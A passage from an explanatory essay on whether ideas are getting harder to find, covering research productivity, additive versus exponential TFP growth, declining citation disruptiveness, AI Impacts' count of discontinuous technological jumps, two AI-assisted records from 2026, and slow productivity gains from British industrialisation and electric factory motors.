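Kremer's equation for population and technology has the same form, with φ equal to 1 − β.

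For growth to stay steady, the rise in S^λ has to cancel the fall in A^(−β). This happens when

growth rate of technology = λ × growth rate of research ÷ β.

Steady growth therefore needs ever more researchers, just as it needs a growing population in Kremer's version.

Suppose λ is 1 and β is 3, which is close to the estimate for the American economy. When TFP doubles, the same number of researchers produces an eighth of the percentage growth, because 2³ is 8. TFP doubles in about 70 years at 1% growth a year, so keeping up that rate requires eight times as many researchers by the end of that period, or about 3% more every year. If the number of researchers stayed fixed, TFP would take about 230 years to double.

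The estimate of β is much lower for computer chips, at about 0.2, which means that each doubling of the number of transistors on a chip makes the next one only about 15% harder. But that number doubled more than twenty times between 1971 and 2014, so the next doubling became about 18 times harder over the period. Research productivity therefore fell faster per year in chips than in the economy as a whole, even though each doubling reduced it by much less.

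These values of β assume that λ is 1, and the data can't easily separate the two. If λ is 0.5, a 23-fold increase in research should have raised growth only about fivefold. That leaves a smaller shortfall to explain by fishing out, and β for the whole economy falls to a little under 2. The difference affects any prediction based on the equation of what a sudden increase in research would do, including forecasts of the effect of AI.

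### Less able researchers

Research productivity could also have fallen because researchers became less able on average. Ekerdt and Wu (2024) argue in *Self-Selection and the Diminishing Returns of Research* that as a larger share of the workforce went into research, the people who joined had less ability for it.

Suppose the 100 most talented people become researchers and each produces ten ideas a year. Later another 100 join, and each produces four. Total output rises from 1,000 ideas a year to 1,400, but output per researcher falls from ten to seven. A study that divided the number of ideas by the number of researchers would find a 30% drop in research productivity, even though ideas were just as easy to find as before.

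Ekerdt and Wu estimated the size of this effect with a model in which people choose between research and other work, fitted to data on earnings and on the share of workers in research. They found that researchers' average ability had fallen substantially. This part of the decline is temporary, because research can't keep taking a larger share of the workforce forever. Allowing for it nearly doubled the long-run growth in income per person that this kind of model predicts.

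Researchers' ability is hard to observe, and here it is inferred from a model of who chooses to do research and what they earn. The argument also explains only part of the decline. In these models, even growth at double the predicted rate depends on the number of researchers continuing to rise.

### Good ideas but little growth

*Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas* (Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues, 2026) separates two steps, in which companies turn research into ideas and then ideas into growth. Bloom and colleagues compare research directly with growth, so a failure at either step would look the same in their figures.

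Fort and colleagues tracked the patents of all US companies over 45 years, using patents to measure ideas. They found that:

- The number of patents per unit of research input rose.
- A given percentage increase in research went with at least as large a percentage increase in patents as before.
- Companies whose patenting grew faster also had faster growth in output per worker, and this link stayed fairly steady.
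- Growth that had nothing to do with patents declined.

If this is right, companies still find ideas and benefit from them, but something else has slowed the companies' growth. The 2025 version of the study also found little evidence of a general decline in high-quality patents, which partly answers the worry that companies now patent more trivial things.

The results conflict less with those of Bloom and colleagues than the two titles suggest. The steady link is between *growth* in patents and *growth* in productivity. A company that files 100 patents every year has no growth in patenting, so it has to file more each year to keep getting the associated productivity growth. Unless patents per unit of research rise fast enough, that takes more and more research, much as the idea production function predicts. The two papers disagree mainly about why growth slowed. Fort and colleagues place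 the decline in the part of growth that patents don't explain, although that part could include unpatented ideas that have become harder to find.

Ando, Bessen and Wang (2025) reached a similar conclusion in *The Rising Returns to R&D*, using US manufacturing data for 1976 to 2018. An extra dollar of R&D raised a company's output by much more at the end of the period than at the start. Overall productivity could stagnate anyway, they argue, because rivals made the results of R&D obsolete sooner. A company that improves its product by 10% but loses the advantage in three years instead of ten has to do more research to stay ahead. A post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, also titled *The Rising Returns to R&D* (2025), calls this "one hypothesis", which seems fair because Ando, Bessen and Wang infer the faster obsolescence from an estimate and don't observe it directly.

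Asterisk's *Ideas Aren't Getting Harder to Find*, an essay for general readers, suggests that ideas may have become harder to sell. Whether more researchers would help depends on the cause of the slowdown. *AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth*, from the Economic Innovation Group (EIG), a US think tank, notes that adding enough researchers would bring back fast growth if the main problem is a smaller gain per researcher. If the problem lies in what happens after an invention, many of the extra ideas would have little effect.

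### Did productivity growth ever slow down?

The debate so far assumes that a healthy economy grows by a constant percentage each year. Philippon finds that American total factor productivity (TFP) has instead risen by a roughly constant amount each year since the 1930s. If so, progress has not slowed. The percentage growth rate falls because the same amount is added to a larger total each year, which would happen without any change in research or markets.

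Acceleration is then rare, because it happens only when the yearly gain itself gets larger. Philippon finds three such changes since 1600. He uses British income per person as a rough guide to TFP before the First World War, and uses American TFP itself after 1890. He sets each country's 1890 level to 1.

| Country and period | Yearly gain in TFP | Gain as a share of TFP at the start |
|---|---|---|
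| Britain, 1650–1830 | 0.0014 | 0.35% |
| Britain, 1830–1914 | 0.0058 | 0.8% |
| United States, 1890–1933 | 0.017 | 1.7% |
| United States, 1933–2019 | 0.057 | 3.3% |

One year of progress after 1933 therefore equaled 3.4 years of progress between 1890 and 1933. Philippon links the change around 1930 to the spread of electric power and the internal combustion engine, which are also central to Gordon's account. Gordon sees a burst of growth that faded, while Philippon sees a permanent move to larger yearly gains. Philippon estimates a 0.5% to 1% chance of another such change in any given year.

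A burst of progress also has a larger lasting effect if growth is exponential than if it is additive. Philippon imagines that the American boom of the 1930s had come twenty years earlier. Output per hour today would be twice as high if growth were exponential, because every later gain would have built on a higher level, but GDP would be only about 15% higher if growth were additive. With population held constant, American GDP doubles by 2060 in an exponential forecast made in 2020 and rises by 59% in an additive one.

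Living standards can rise by more each year even when TFP rises by the same amount. Higher TFP makes it worthwhile to build more machines, which raise output further, so the yearly gain in output per hour keeps growing, though its percentage growth falls towards zero.

The additive measure doesn't remove every slowdown. The next table gives average yearly gains as a percentage of the American TFP level in 1947.

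| | 1947–1990 | 1991–2019 |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 2.3% | 2.7% |
| Denmark | 2.6% | 2.6% |
| Sweden | 2.2% | 2.8% |
| Euro area | 3.7% | 1.6% |
| Japan | 2.9% | 1.2% |

The euro area and Japan slowed sharply, by more than Philippon would expect from countries that had finished catching up with the United States. A worldwide shortage of new ideas alone would not easily explain why Denmark and Sweden avoided this slowdown.

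Even the American result depends partly on education. Philippon's preferred measure includes the effects of better schooling in TFP. When he removes them, as Gordon does, the yearly gains shrink somewhat over time, although the trend is too weak to distinguish from chance. If schooling can't improve again as much as it did in the twentieth century, future gains could be smaller.

A commenter in the Effective Altruism Forum's *Discussion on Thomas Philippon's paper on TFP growth being linear* cites a critique with a different objection, that exponential curves fit the longest records better and that straight lines fit recent data better mainly because of how the two models treat random variation. In the additive model, shocks stay the same size, while in the exponential one they grow with the economy, and American shocks have stayed about the same size. This could affect Jones and colleagues'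 main test, which scores each model on its whole range of predictions. It is a weaker answer to Philippon's simpler comparison, in which single ten-year forecasts from the exponential model also missed by more. Over several centuries, the two views differ less than they seem to, because a series of straight lines, each steeper than the last, can look much like an exponential curve.

Jones and colleagues also found that data up to 1960 were not enough to settle the question, and that professional forecasters already behave as if growth were additive. Their result implies a β close to 1, much lower than the estimate of about 3 from research spending. If β is 1, the yearly gain depends only on the number of researchers. But the effective number of researchers has risen 23-fold since the 1930s and the yearly gain hasn't risen with it, so the absolute gain per researcher has fallen about 23-fold.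 Additive growth changes the answer to whether progress has slowed, but Philippon accepts that it doesn't necessarily explain this fall.

For computer chips, the choice of measure does reverse the answer. Philippon reports an argument by Alexey Guzey and co-authors that the number of transistors *added* per researcher has risen. Doubling every two years from 1971 to 2014 multiplies the number of transistors by about three million. The number of researchers grew 18-fold, so each one adds well over 100,000 times as many transistors as in 1971. This seems a poor measure of progress, since the millionth transistor is worth far less than the first.

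### Are papers and patents less disruptive?

Citations offer evidence that doesn't depend on productivity figures. In *Papers and Patents Are Becoming Less Disruptive over Time* (2023), Michael Park, Erin Leahey and Russell Funk studied 45 million papers and 3.9 million patents using the CD index, which measures whether later authors who cite a piece of work also cite the earlier work it built on. If they don't, the new work has probably replaced the earlier work.

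To score a paper, the researchers take everything published in the next five years that cites the paper or any of its references:

CD index = (works citing only the paper − works citing both the paper and its references) ÷ all these works.

If six later works cite only the paper, two cite it along with its references, and two cite only the references, the index is (6 − 2) ÷ 10, or 0.4. The highest possible score is 1, for a paper that completely displaces its predecessors, and the lowest is −1. James Watson and Francis Crick's 1953 paper on the structure of DNA scores 0.62.

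Between 1945 and 2010 the average score fell from 0.52 to 0.04 in the social sciences and from 0.36 to about zero in the physical sciences. For patents on drugs and medicine it fell from 0.38 in 1980 to 0.03 in 2010.

*Dataset Artefacts Are the Hidden Drivers of the Declining Disruptiveness in Science* (Vincent Holst et al., 2024) argues that much of the measured decline in disruptiveness came from missing data. If a database lists no references for a paper, it can't show later works citing those references, so the paper gets the maximum disruptiveness score of 1 as long as anyone cites it. Entries with no references were more common for older papers, and in many cases the paper did have references that the database had failed to record.

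The effect can be large. If 30% of old papers have no recorded references and all the others score zero, the average score is 0.3. If the share of papers without recorded references falls to 5%, the average drops to 0.05 without any change in science. Holst and co-authors found that a plotting error had hidden these papers from the original study's charts, and that their declining share could account for the reported fall.

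Park, Leahey and Funk replied to their critics in *Robust Evidence for Declining Disruptiveness* (2025). They used the dataset their critics preferred, removed the papers without references, and still found a statistically significant decline. They added that this dataset had nearly three times as many papers without references as their own, and that their critics' own regression also showed a decline. This is a good reply to the claim that missing references explain the whole decline, but the original figures still exaggerate it because their averages include false perfect scores.

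Another problem is that papers now list many more references than they did in 1945. A longer list is more likely to include both a paper and something it cited, which lowers that paper's disruption score even if the paper is just as original. Kelly and colleagues, who compared the wording of patents instead of their citations, found a wave of breakthroughs beginning around 1985, when patents' disruption scores were falling.

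Major discoveries can remain as frequent as before even when the average disruptiveness of papers and patents falls. Park and his colleagues found that the number of highly disruptive papers and patents each year stayed fairly stable while the total number published grew enormously. By that count, researchers make about as many big advances a year as they did decades ago, although there are now far more researchers.

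## How often has one invention brought a century's progress at once?

An average rate of progress can hide sudden jumps. Sometimes a single ship, bridge or bomb improves on everything before it by as much as the old trend would have in centuries. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020) examined 38 trends in about 21 areas of technology and found ten events that clearly brought more than a century of progress at once.

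### Measuring a jump

A jump's size is the number of years its progress would have taken at the previous rate, minus the years that passed. In the earlier example, the rise from 600 to 800 units was a jump of 95 years. A century of stagnation followed by a century's worth of progress at once therefore counts as zero. AI Impacts reports every discontinuity of at least ten years and calls those of at least 100 years "large".

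The difficult part is deciding on the previous rate. The researchers usually assume that a trend is linear or exponential, choose the stretch of history that seems to belong to it, and take the average rate between its first and last points. Two earlier points are enough for the calculation, but with so little data a new record can be centuries ahead of the trend by chance.

For example, Christopher Columbus crossed the Atlantic faster on his second voyage than on his first, and by this method the improvement counts as 1,465 years of progress. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in transatlantic passenger travel* attributes it to factors other than technology, such as chance, an experienced crew, and a known destination. The researchers therefore also judged whether each discontinuity was "robust", meaning a clear departure from a well-established trend, and found that most were not.

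| | All | Robust |
|---|---|---|
| Discontinuities of 10 years or more | 88 | 20 |
| Discontinuities of 100 years or more | 39 | 14 |
| Trends with at least one of 10 years or more | 20 of 38 | 16 of 38 |
| Trends with at least one of 100 years or more | 15 of 38 | 12 of 38 |

Ten events account for the 14 large, robust discontinuities, because one event can set records on several measures.

| Event | What jumped | Years of progress |
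|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | Height of structures | over 1,000 |
| First transatlantic telegraph, 1858 | Speed of a short message | 2,085 |
| SS *Great Eastern*, 1858 | Size of ships | about 400 |
| Second transatlantic telegraph, 1866 | Speed of a short message | 1,335 |
| Paris Gun, 1918 | Height reached by any man-made object | 227 |
| First nonstop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of crossing | 351 |
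| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | Length of a bridge span | over 100 |
| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Energy per weight of explosive | about 7,000 |
| Intercontinental missile, 1957 | Speed of delivering a weapon across the Atlantic | about 500 |
| The superconductor YBa₂Cu₃O₇, 1987 | Warmest temperature of superconduction | 140 |

On average, a trend had one of these jumps per thousand years of records, and the jumps made up 14% of its total progress. But nine of the ten jumps happened between 1858 and 1987. In that period, there was one about every 14 years across all 38 measures, so someone who followed all of them would have seen several jumps, but probably none in any given measure.

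### Nuclear weapons

Grace (2015), one of the investigation's main authors, described the largest jump in terms of tree stumps. The weight of explosive needed to blow up one stump in the year 800 could blow up a little over three in the 1930s and about nine thousand a decade later. The energy in a given weight of explosive had doubled less than twice in 1,100 years before doubling more than eleven times at once.

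Grace estimated that the atomic bomb brought about 6,000 years of progress at once. AI Impacts' later *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* gives about 7,000 years, or somewhere above 3,000 if the trend leaves out early gunpowder. These figures all measure progress in doublings. Measured in stumps, progress before 1945 was about two stumps in eleven centuries, and the bomb was worth several million years of progress at that rate.

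The jump was so large because chemical explosives release energy from the bonds between atoms, while nuclear weapons release the far greater energy inside the nucleus. Engineers had no intermediate source of energy with which to make gradual progress.

A general planning a bombing campaign might care more about the cost of an explosion than the weight of the explosive. AI Impacts estimated the cost, in 2014 dollars, of an explosion equal to one ton of TNT.

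| Explosive | Cost per ton of TNT equivalent |
|---|---|
| Ammonium nitrate, 1920 | $5,600 |
| TNT, 1920 | $10,500 |
| One more atomic bomb, 1946 | $16,800 |
| The first nine atomic bombs, including the wartime programme that developed them | $111,000 |
| American nuclear weapons planned in 2013 | about $400 |

The comparison is rough because the prices for TNT and ammonium nitrate cover only the explosive, and a finished conventional bomb cost more. Still, there is no sign that the first nuclear weapons were much cheaper for the damage they did. They brought thousands of years of progress in energy per kilogram, but perhaps none in energy per dollar. The large savings came later.

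### Crossing the Atlantic

Four of the ten events concern the speed of crossing the Atlantic. Until 1858 a message from New York to London travelled by ship, which took more than a week. The first telegraph cable cut this to hours, a discontinuity of 2,085 years according to AI Impacts' *Historic trends in transatlantic message speed*.

That figure is for a message of 140 characters, a length the researchers admit they chose somewhat arbitrarily. The cable took 16½ hours to transmit a 98-word message from Queen Victoria. At that speed, 1,400 words would have taken about ten days, so a ship would have carried a long letter about as quickly. The cable failed after six weeks, and messages went back to travelling by ship until 1866, when a permanent cable produced a second jump of 1,335 years.

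Other measures of telecommunications show nothing comparable. For example, AI Impacts found no discontinuity of even ten years' progress between 1840 and 2015 in a measure that combines how much information a link can carry with how far.

The nonstop Atlantic flight of 1919 shows how steady improvement can produce a jump. John Alcock and Arthur Brown flew from Newfoundland to Ireland in a modified bomber at 106 knots, around four times the speed of the fastest liners. Aeroplanes had been getting faster since 1903, when the Wright brothers' machine could already fly at about 30 miles per hour, roughly the speed of a record-breaking liner in 1909. But the early machines could fly only a few hundred feet, and aeroplane speeds didn't count towards the Atlantic record until one could fly about 1,600 miles without landing. The 1919 flight therefore added sixteen years of improvement to the record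 at once.

The same thing happened with missiles in 1957. A missile coasts for most of its flight, like a thrown stone, so it can cross an ocean only if it starts out at thousands of knots. The first one with enough range therefore had to be far faster than any aircraft. Someone following the range and speed of rockets could have seen this jump coming, even though it wasn't predictable from the record for crossing the Atlantic.

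### Famous inventions without a jump

Many famous inventions barely changed the trends they were part of. Penicillin did not cause a discontinuity in American deaths from syphilis, which were already falling. Eli Whitney's cotton gin of 1793 was 10 to 25 years ahead of the previous trend in cotton cleaned per worker, though the data are doubtful. The energy of particle accelerators rose without ever jumping ten years ahead of its trend.

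Computer chess improved even more smoothly. According to AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI*, the largest jump in the best program's rating between 1984 and 2018 came in 2008 and equaled only four years of progress at the usual rate. The jump was partly due to a change in testing, since the Swedish association that compiled the ratings began using faster computers at about the same time as a stronger program appeared.

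In image recognition, the best-known leap came from AlexNet, a neural network that entered the annual ImageNet competition in 2012. Every team in the previous two years had mislabelled at least 25% of the images, but AlexNet mislabelled only 16.4%. AI Impacts' *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition* puts it three years ahead of the trend if we measure progress in percentage points of error, four if we count halvings of the error rate, and six if we use 1 divided by the error rate. However, the competition was only two years old, so there was very little data from which to estimate a trend.

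### How far to trust the counts

The researchers began with about ninety suggestions, some sent in for a reward, and favoured technologies and measures that seemed likely to show jumps. As AI Impacts acknowledges, the finding that 12 of 38 trends had a clear century-sized jump is therefore something like an upper limit for similar technologies. Much of the data also came from Wikipedia and other online sources that the researchers had not checked thoroughly.

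The choice of earlier trend can matter even more. When the Eiffel Tower opened in 1889, it was about 10,000 years ahead of the trend in the tallest structures ever built, which had barely risen since the pyramids. It was 54 years ahead of the trend in the tallest existing freestanding structures.

Warships are harder to judge, because the shape of the trend is uncertain as well as its slope. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in ship size* (2019) finds eleven discontinuities in the tonnage of the Royal Navy's largest ships between 1701 and 1867, if growth was first linear and then exponential. The largest, for the iron-hulled HMS *Warrior* of 1860, equals 77 years of progress on the earlier trend. But the record also fits a hyperbola well, with the cube of the tonnage inversely proportional to the years left until about 1869. Measured against that curve, no jump is larger than ten years.

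The same switch reduces how far the *Great Eastern*, a passenger ship about six times the volume of any other then afloat, was ahead of its time from 416 years to 11.

This partly follows from the arithmetic, because a curve that reaches infinity in 1869 predicts ships of every possible size by then, so nothing launched in 1858 can be more than 11 years early. The hyperbola was also a terrible forecast. Warships did not grow without limit by 1869, and more than forty years passed before anyone built a liner with a greater gross tonnage than the *Great Eastern*. But the hyperbola does show that warships were growing at a rising percentage rate before 1860, so the exponential calculation seems to overstate how many years of progress the jumps represented.

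We can avoid choosing a curve by asking how long other shipbuilders took to catch up. Nuño Sempere's *Discontinuous progress in technological trends*, an independent check on the investigation, puts the *Great Eastern* about 40 years ahead in length. That is a tenth of the exponential estimate, because ships grew much faster after 1858 than before. A discontinuity of 400 years means that the old trend would have needed 400 years to reach the same point, even though the world might have reached it much sooner.

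### Were many people trying?

Critics of using these cases to predict other technologies argue that jumps tend to happen where few people were trying to make progress. If thousands of engineers compete to improve something, they find the small improvements first and make them one at a time. A measure that nobody cares about can stay flat for centuries and then jump when someone has a reason to change it. AI Impacts' *Were nuclear weapons cost-effective explosives?* suggests the same explanation for why the bomb greatly increased explosive energy per unit of weight but did not transform cost, which armies had always wanted to reduce.

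The Paris Gun is a good example. The German army built it to shell Paris from 75 miles away and frighten its people. The shells rose about 25 miles, while the previous record was about one mile. That height was a by-product of the range. Engineers could perhaps have built such a gun earlier if anyone had wanted an inaccurate weapon with a tiny payload. The ship *Great Eastern* was larger than its owners could use. Its first Atlantic voyage brought in $120,000 instead of the $700,000 they had expected.

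AI Impacts found more discontinuities in measures of a single product feature, such as a ship's size, than in measures closer to what the product was for. The 16 feature measures averaged 4.6 discontinuities each, and the other 22 measures averaged 0.7. Ocean liners, whose owners competed for a speed record called the Blue Riband, improved in small steps for decades.

Superconductors are harder for the critics to explain. Physicists had been looking for ones that work at higher temperatures since 1911, yet in 1987 the record temperature still jumped by the equivalent of 140 years of progress at the earlier rate. They may not have been looking in the right place, because most of them understood the accepted theory to rule out superconduction above about 30 kelvin. The atomic bomb is also hard to explain, since it took an enormous effort. But that effort began suddenly too, because most physicists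 had thought a bomb impossible a few years earlier.

Some jumps mark the start of faster progress. The superconductor record rose by 0.41 degrees a year before the new materials and 5.7 degrees a year afterwards. By a quick count, 15 of the 38 trends changed pace sharply at some point, and in 14 of them at least one such change coincided with a discontinuity. The pyramids are the most extreme exception. The height record rose from 62.5 to 146.5 metres in about a century, then stood for nearly four thousand years.

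### Two records that fell in 2026

The calculations below apply AI Impacts' method to two results from 2026, one in mathematics and one in code-breaking, that people achieved with the help of AI. AI Impacts did not do these calculations.

A matrix is a grid of numbers, and multiplying two n-by-n matrices by the textbook method takes about n³ arithmetic operations. Mathematicians have long looked for methods with an exponent below 3. Volker Strassen reached 2.81 in 1969, and Don Coppersmith and Shmuel Winograd published a method with an exponent of about 2.3755 in 1990. Then progress almost stopped. *A Refined Laser Method and Faster Matrix Multiplication* (2020) reduced the exponent from 2.37287 to 2.37286, and *More Asymmetry Yields Faster Matrix Multiplication* (2024) reduced it to about 2.3713.

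In October 2026 OpenAI proved that the exponent of matrix multiplication is at most 2.25. With this bound, doubling the size of very large matrices multiplies the work by about 4.8 instead of 5.2. How many years of progress this represents depends almost entirely on which past period it is compared with.

| Reference period | Average fall in the exponent per year | Years of progress in the fall from 2.3713 to 2.25 |
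|---|---|---|
| 1969–1990 | 0.021 | 6 |
| 1969–2024 | 0.0079 | 15 |
| 1990–2024 | 0.00012 | about 1,000 |

Subtracting the two years since 2024 leaves discontinuities of about 4, 13 and 1,000 years. A forecaster in 2024, after more than three decades of tiny gains, would have calculated something closest to the last figure, so this was a real break with the trend. But the size of that figure means very little, because dividing by a rate near zero turns any substantial improvement into centuries of progress. At the pace of 2012 to 2020, the same fall would equal nearly 50,000 years of progress.

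This jump is a counterexample to the idea that jumps happen only in neglected problems, since many mathematicians had worked on the problem. But they had mostly refined one approach. Every record since 1986 had applied the laser method to the same family of mathematical objects, while OpenAI's proof starts from the multiplication of polynomials. *Tensor value and the 9/4 bound for matrix multiplication* (Doğan, Lysikov and colleagues, 2026) soon simplified the proof and extended it beyond the complex numbers that OpenAI had considered.

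The exponent is also a poor guide to practical speed, because it describes how the work grows as matrices become enormous. *What the Machine Invented* (2026) notes that OpenAI's argument gives "no competitive finite matrix size", meaning no size at which it would beat existing methods. *Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings* (2026) supplied an explicit algorithm the same month, but an explicit algorithm isn't necessarily faster at the sizes people use.

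This jump is also unlikely to start a period of faster progress on the same measure. *Multiplying matrices via polynomials* (2026) showed that the ingredients of its own version of the proof could not give a lower exponent. In November OpenAI released a proof that no exact method can go below 2.25. According to Andreas Maier's *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (2026), it comes with a formalization of the exponent in Lean, a language in which a computer checks each step. Kasanmascheff, in *OpenAI Claims to Have Found the Fundamental Speed Limit of Matrix Multiplication*, treats the lower bound as unconfirmed and reports a contradictory claim by the mathematician Zhi-Wei Sun that the best exponent is 2.

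The code-breaking record was much less surprising. RSA encryption relies on it being hard to find the two prime numbers whose product is a given very large number, and researchers test how hard this is on a published list of challenge numbers. The record stood at 829 bits (binary digits) from February 2020. In September 2026 it rose to 862 bits and then, 16 days later, to 896, according to PostQuantum.com's *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (2026). In both cases AI coding agents adapted existing software to run on graphics chips.

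Between December 2009 and February 2020, the record rose from 768 to 829 bits, or about 6 bits a year. At that rate, the next 67 bits would have taken about 11 years. They took six and a half, so the new record of 896 bits came between four and five years early. But from 1991, when the record was 330 bits, to 2020, it rose by an average of about 17 bits a year, and on that trend 896 bits came nearly three years late. AI Impacts counts an advance as a discontinuity only if it is at least ten years ahead of the trend, so this one doesn't qualify on either measure.

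## How fast was change during the industrial revolutions?

An industrial revolution changes many industries at once, so its effects should appear in figures for the whole economy, not only in records such as the size of ships. Between 1760 and 1860 Britain adopted spinning machines, cheap iron, steam engines and railways, yet most recent estimates of its productivity growth in that period are below 1% a year. American productivity grew fastest between about 1920 and 1970, decades after the inventions behind much of that growth.

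### Britain's slow take-off

Later estimates suggest that growth in Britain was more gradual than the sudden late-eighteenth-century take-off historians once pictured. Phyllis Deane and W. A. Cole estimated in the 1960s that British income per person grew about 1.6% a year between 1801 and 1831. In the 1980s Nicholas Crafts and Knick Harley recalculated output, and Crafts put growth over the same period at about 0.5%. Income doubles in 43 years at the older rate and in more than 130 at the newer one. The slower growth also implies that Britain was already richer in the mid-eighteenth century than previously thought.

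The revision came partly from giving cotton less weight. Cotton and iron grew fast, but they began as a small part of the economy. If an industry that makes 1% of a country's output grows 8% a year while everything else grows 0.5%, total output grows only about 0.6%.

| Year | Fast industry's share of output | Growth of the whole economy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 0.6% a year |
| 20 | 4% | 0.8% a year |
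| 40 | 15% | 1.6% a year |

The economy's growth rate nearly triples in this example, even though no industry's growth speeds up. A historian who uses good records for cotton and iron to represent trades with poor records will date the take-off much too early. The table also values output at the starting prices, but cotton cloth became much cheaper. If output is valued at later prices, the fast-growing industry counts for less and the economy grows more slowly.

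Crafts later revised his figures after new research showed that more people already worked in industry in the mid-eighteenth century than he had assumed. If fewer workers moved into industry afterwards, output per worker must have risen faster to produce the same total. His new estimate of industrial productivity growth was higher than those of the 1980s but still below estimates from before the 1980s, and he still concluded that growth was generally slow.

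### Did growth begin in 1600?

Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson (2025), in *When Did Growth Begin?*, date the start of English productivity growth to about 1600, well before the factories. They infer productivity from wages and population, using the Malthusian link in Kremer's theory:

log of wages = constant + log of productivity − α × log of population

Here α measures how strongly population pushes wages down. We can estimate it from the plagues that began with the Black Death of 1348, because they halved the population for reasons unrelated to technology. Wages rose as people died, then fell as the population recovered. By 1630 both wages and population were almost exactly where they had been in 1300, which suggests that productivity had not grown in more than three centuries. After that, population and wages rose together.

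| Period | TFP growth per decade | Years to double at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1250–1590 | 0% | – |
| 1600–1800 | 2% | 350 |
| 1810–1860 | 5% | 142 |

A decade of progress after 1810 was therefore equal to about 25 years at the earlier rate. The later rate was still only about a quarter of the American rate for 1920–70 in Gordon's figures.

Output grew faster than TFP partly because land became less important. Steam engines burned coal, so energy depended less on land. Suppose population grows 1% a year and land receives 40% of income. The extra workers then reduce output per worker by about 0.4% a year. If land's share falls to 10%, the loss is about 0.1%, so output per worker grows 0.3 percentage points faster even if TFP growth stays the same.

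The size of the acceleration depends heavily on this adjustment. Bouscasse and colleagues acknowledge that the break around 1810 is much larger without it. An early version of their abstract, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *When Did Growth Begin?* (2021), put growth at 4% a decade from 1600 to 1810, followed by "a rapid acceleration". A 2023 draft put it at 3% a decade up to 1760 and 6% from 1770. The starting date of 1600 did not change between versions.

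Other methods give very different estimates of productivity growth. Gregory Clark's estimates imply that English productivity was no higher in the mid-nineteenth century than in the fifteenth, while Bouscasse and colleagues find that it rose 95% between 1500 and 1850. Their method assumes that employers paid each worker the value of what one more worker would add to output, which they call a strong assumption for preindustrial England. It also counts changes such as the enclosure of common land as productivity growth, so the upturn in 1600 may not have come from new technology.

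### Was 1870 to 1914 the most inventive period in history?

The energy historian Vaclav Smil argues in *Creating the Twentieth Century* (2005) that the years from 1867 to 1914 brought the greatest break in the history of technology. Inventions from those years include the telephone (1876), Nikolaus Otto's four-stroke engine (1876), Thomas Edison's first power stations (1882), Karl Benz's car (1885) and Nikola Tesla's alternating-current motor (1888). Chemists also learned to make ammonia from nitrogen in the air, and a factory began producing it for fertiliser in 1913. People still use all of these or later versions of them.

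Counts of innovations do not clearly support Smil. Field (2003), in *The Most Technologically Progressive Decade of the Century*, cites three counts, by Alfred Kleinknecht, Jacob Schmookler and Gerhard Mensch, that peak in the 1930s. The number of breakthrough patents identified by Kelly and colleagues rose in the 1870s, but also from 1920 and from 1985. None of the ten events that AI Impacts linked to clear jumps of a century or more of progress happened between 1870 and 1914.

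But a count of jumps is a poor test of Smil's claim, because it leaves out inventions, such as the telephone, that had no earlier record to beat. Anyone who counts innovations from a list also has to decide whether nylon matters as much as electric power. A bias towards recent inventions doesn't explain Smil's choice, although older inventions have had longer to prove their importance. His claim is a reasonable judgement about how many parts of life the inventions changed, but there is no agreed measure that could confirm it.

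Invention and measured productivity growth peaked at different times. In Gordon's estimates, which Field reports, American total factor productivity outside farming grew about 0.4% a year between 1870 and 1891, compared with 1.9% a year between 1928 and 1950. At the later rate, the growth of those earlier 21 years would have taken only about four years.

### Why electric motors took decades to raise productivity

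In 1987 the economist Robert Solow remarked that the computer age was visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics. The economic historian Paul David replied that electric power had also been slow to raise productivity, because factories had to change their whole layout to benefit from it. He developed the comparison in *Understanding Digital Technology's Evolution and the Path of Measured Productivity Growth* (2000).

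*From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) describes how factories were powered before electric motors. A steam engine or water wheel turned long metal shafts that hung from the ceiling, and leather belts connected the shafts to the machines. The machines had to stand in rows beneath the shafts. All the shafts turned all day, even if only a few machines were in use, and a breakdown could stop a whole room or factory.

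Electric motors entered these factories in three stages:

- *Line-shaft drive, from the 1880s:* a large motor replaced the steam engine but turned the same shafts. At one Connecticut textile mill, a single motor drove 1,200 looms.
- *Group drive, from the 1890s:* each motor turned a short shaft for one group of machines. Owners could shut down a group that they weren't using, and typically saved 20% to 25% of their coal.
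- *Unit drive, common from the 1920s:* each machine had its own motor, so the shafts and belts could go.

Fuel for power was only about 0.5% to 3% of the cost of production, so a 25% saving in coal cut total costs by less than 1%. Unit drive offered much larger gains because it let owners arrange machines in the order of the work, move materials with overhead cranes, and put up lighter, single-storey buildings. According to reports that an engineering professor collected in 1901, output often rose by 20% or 30% with the same workers, machines and floor space. Those reports came from enthusiasts at technical meetings, so typical gains may have been smaller.

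Manufacturers had good reasons to wait. Many had steam-powered factories that still worked, and replacing them early would have wasted money. Toolmakers had designed their machines for belts and had to redesign them for motors. Unit drive also needed five to seven times as much motor capacity as group drive, because each motor had to handle its own machine's heaviest load. And the price of electricity fell slowly at first. David reports inflation-adjusted declines of 1.3% a year from 1892 to 1902, 6.8% a year over the next decade and 10% a year from 1912 to 1920.

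The next table combines Devine's and David's adoption figures with productivity estimates from David and Wright's *General Purpose Technologies and Productivity Surges* (2003). The last column uses 1889–1909 as the reference period.

| Period | Electric share of power for factory machinery | Manufacturing TFP growth per year | Years of progress per decade |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1889–1909 | under 0.5% to 25% | 0.7% | 10 |
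| 1909–1919 | 25% to 53% | 0.2% | 3 |
| 1919–1929 | 53% to 78% | 5.3% | 74 |
| 1929–1937 | not given | just under 2% | about 28 |

In the 1920s, American factories made as much progress as they would have made in more than seventy years at their earlier rate. This is one of the clearest cases of compressed progress in a major part of an economy. The acceleration was brief, which makes sense if much of the gain came from a reorganisation that each factory could make only once.

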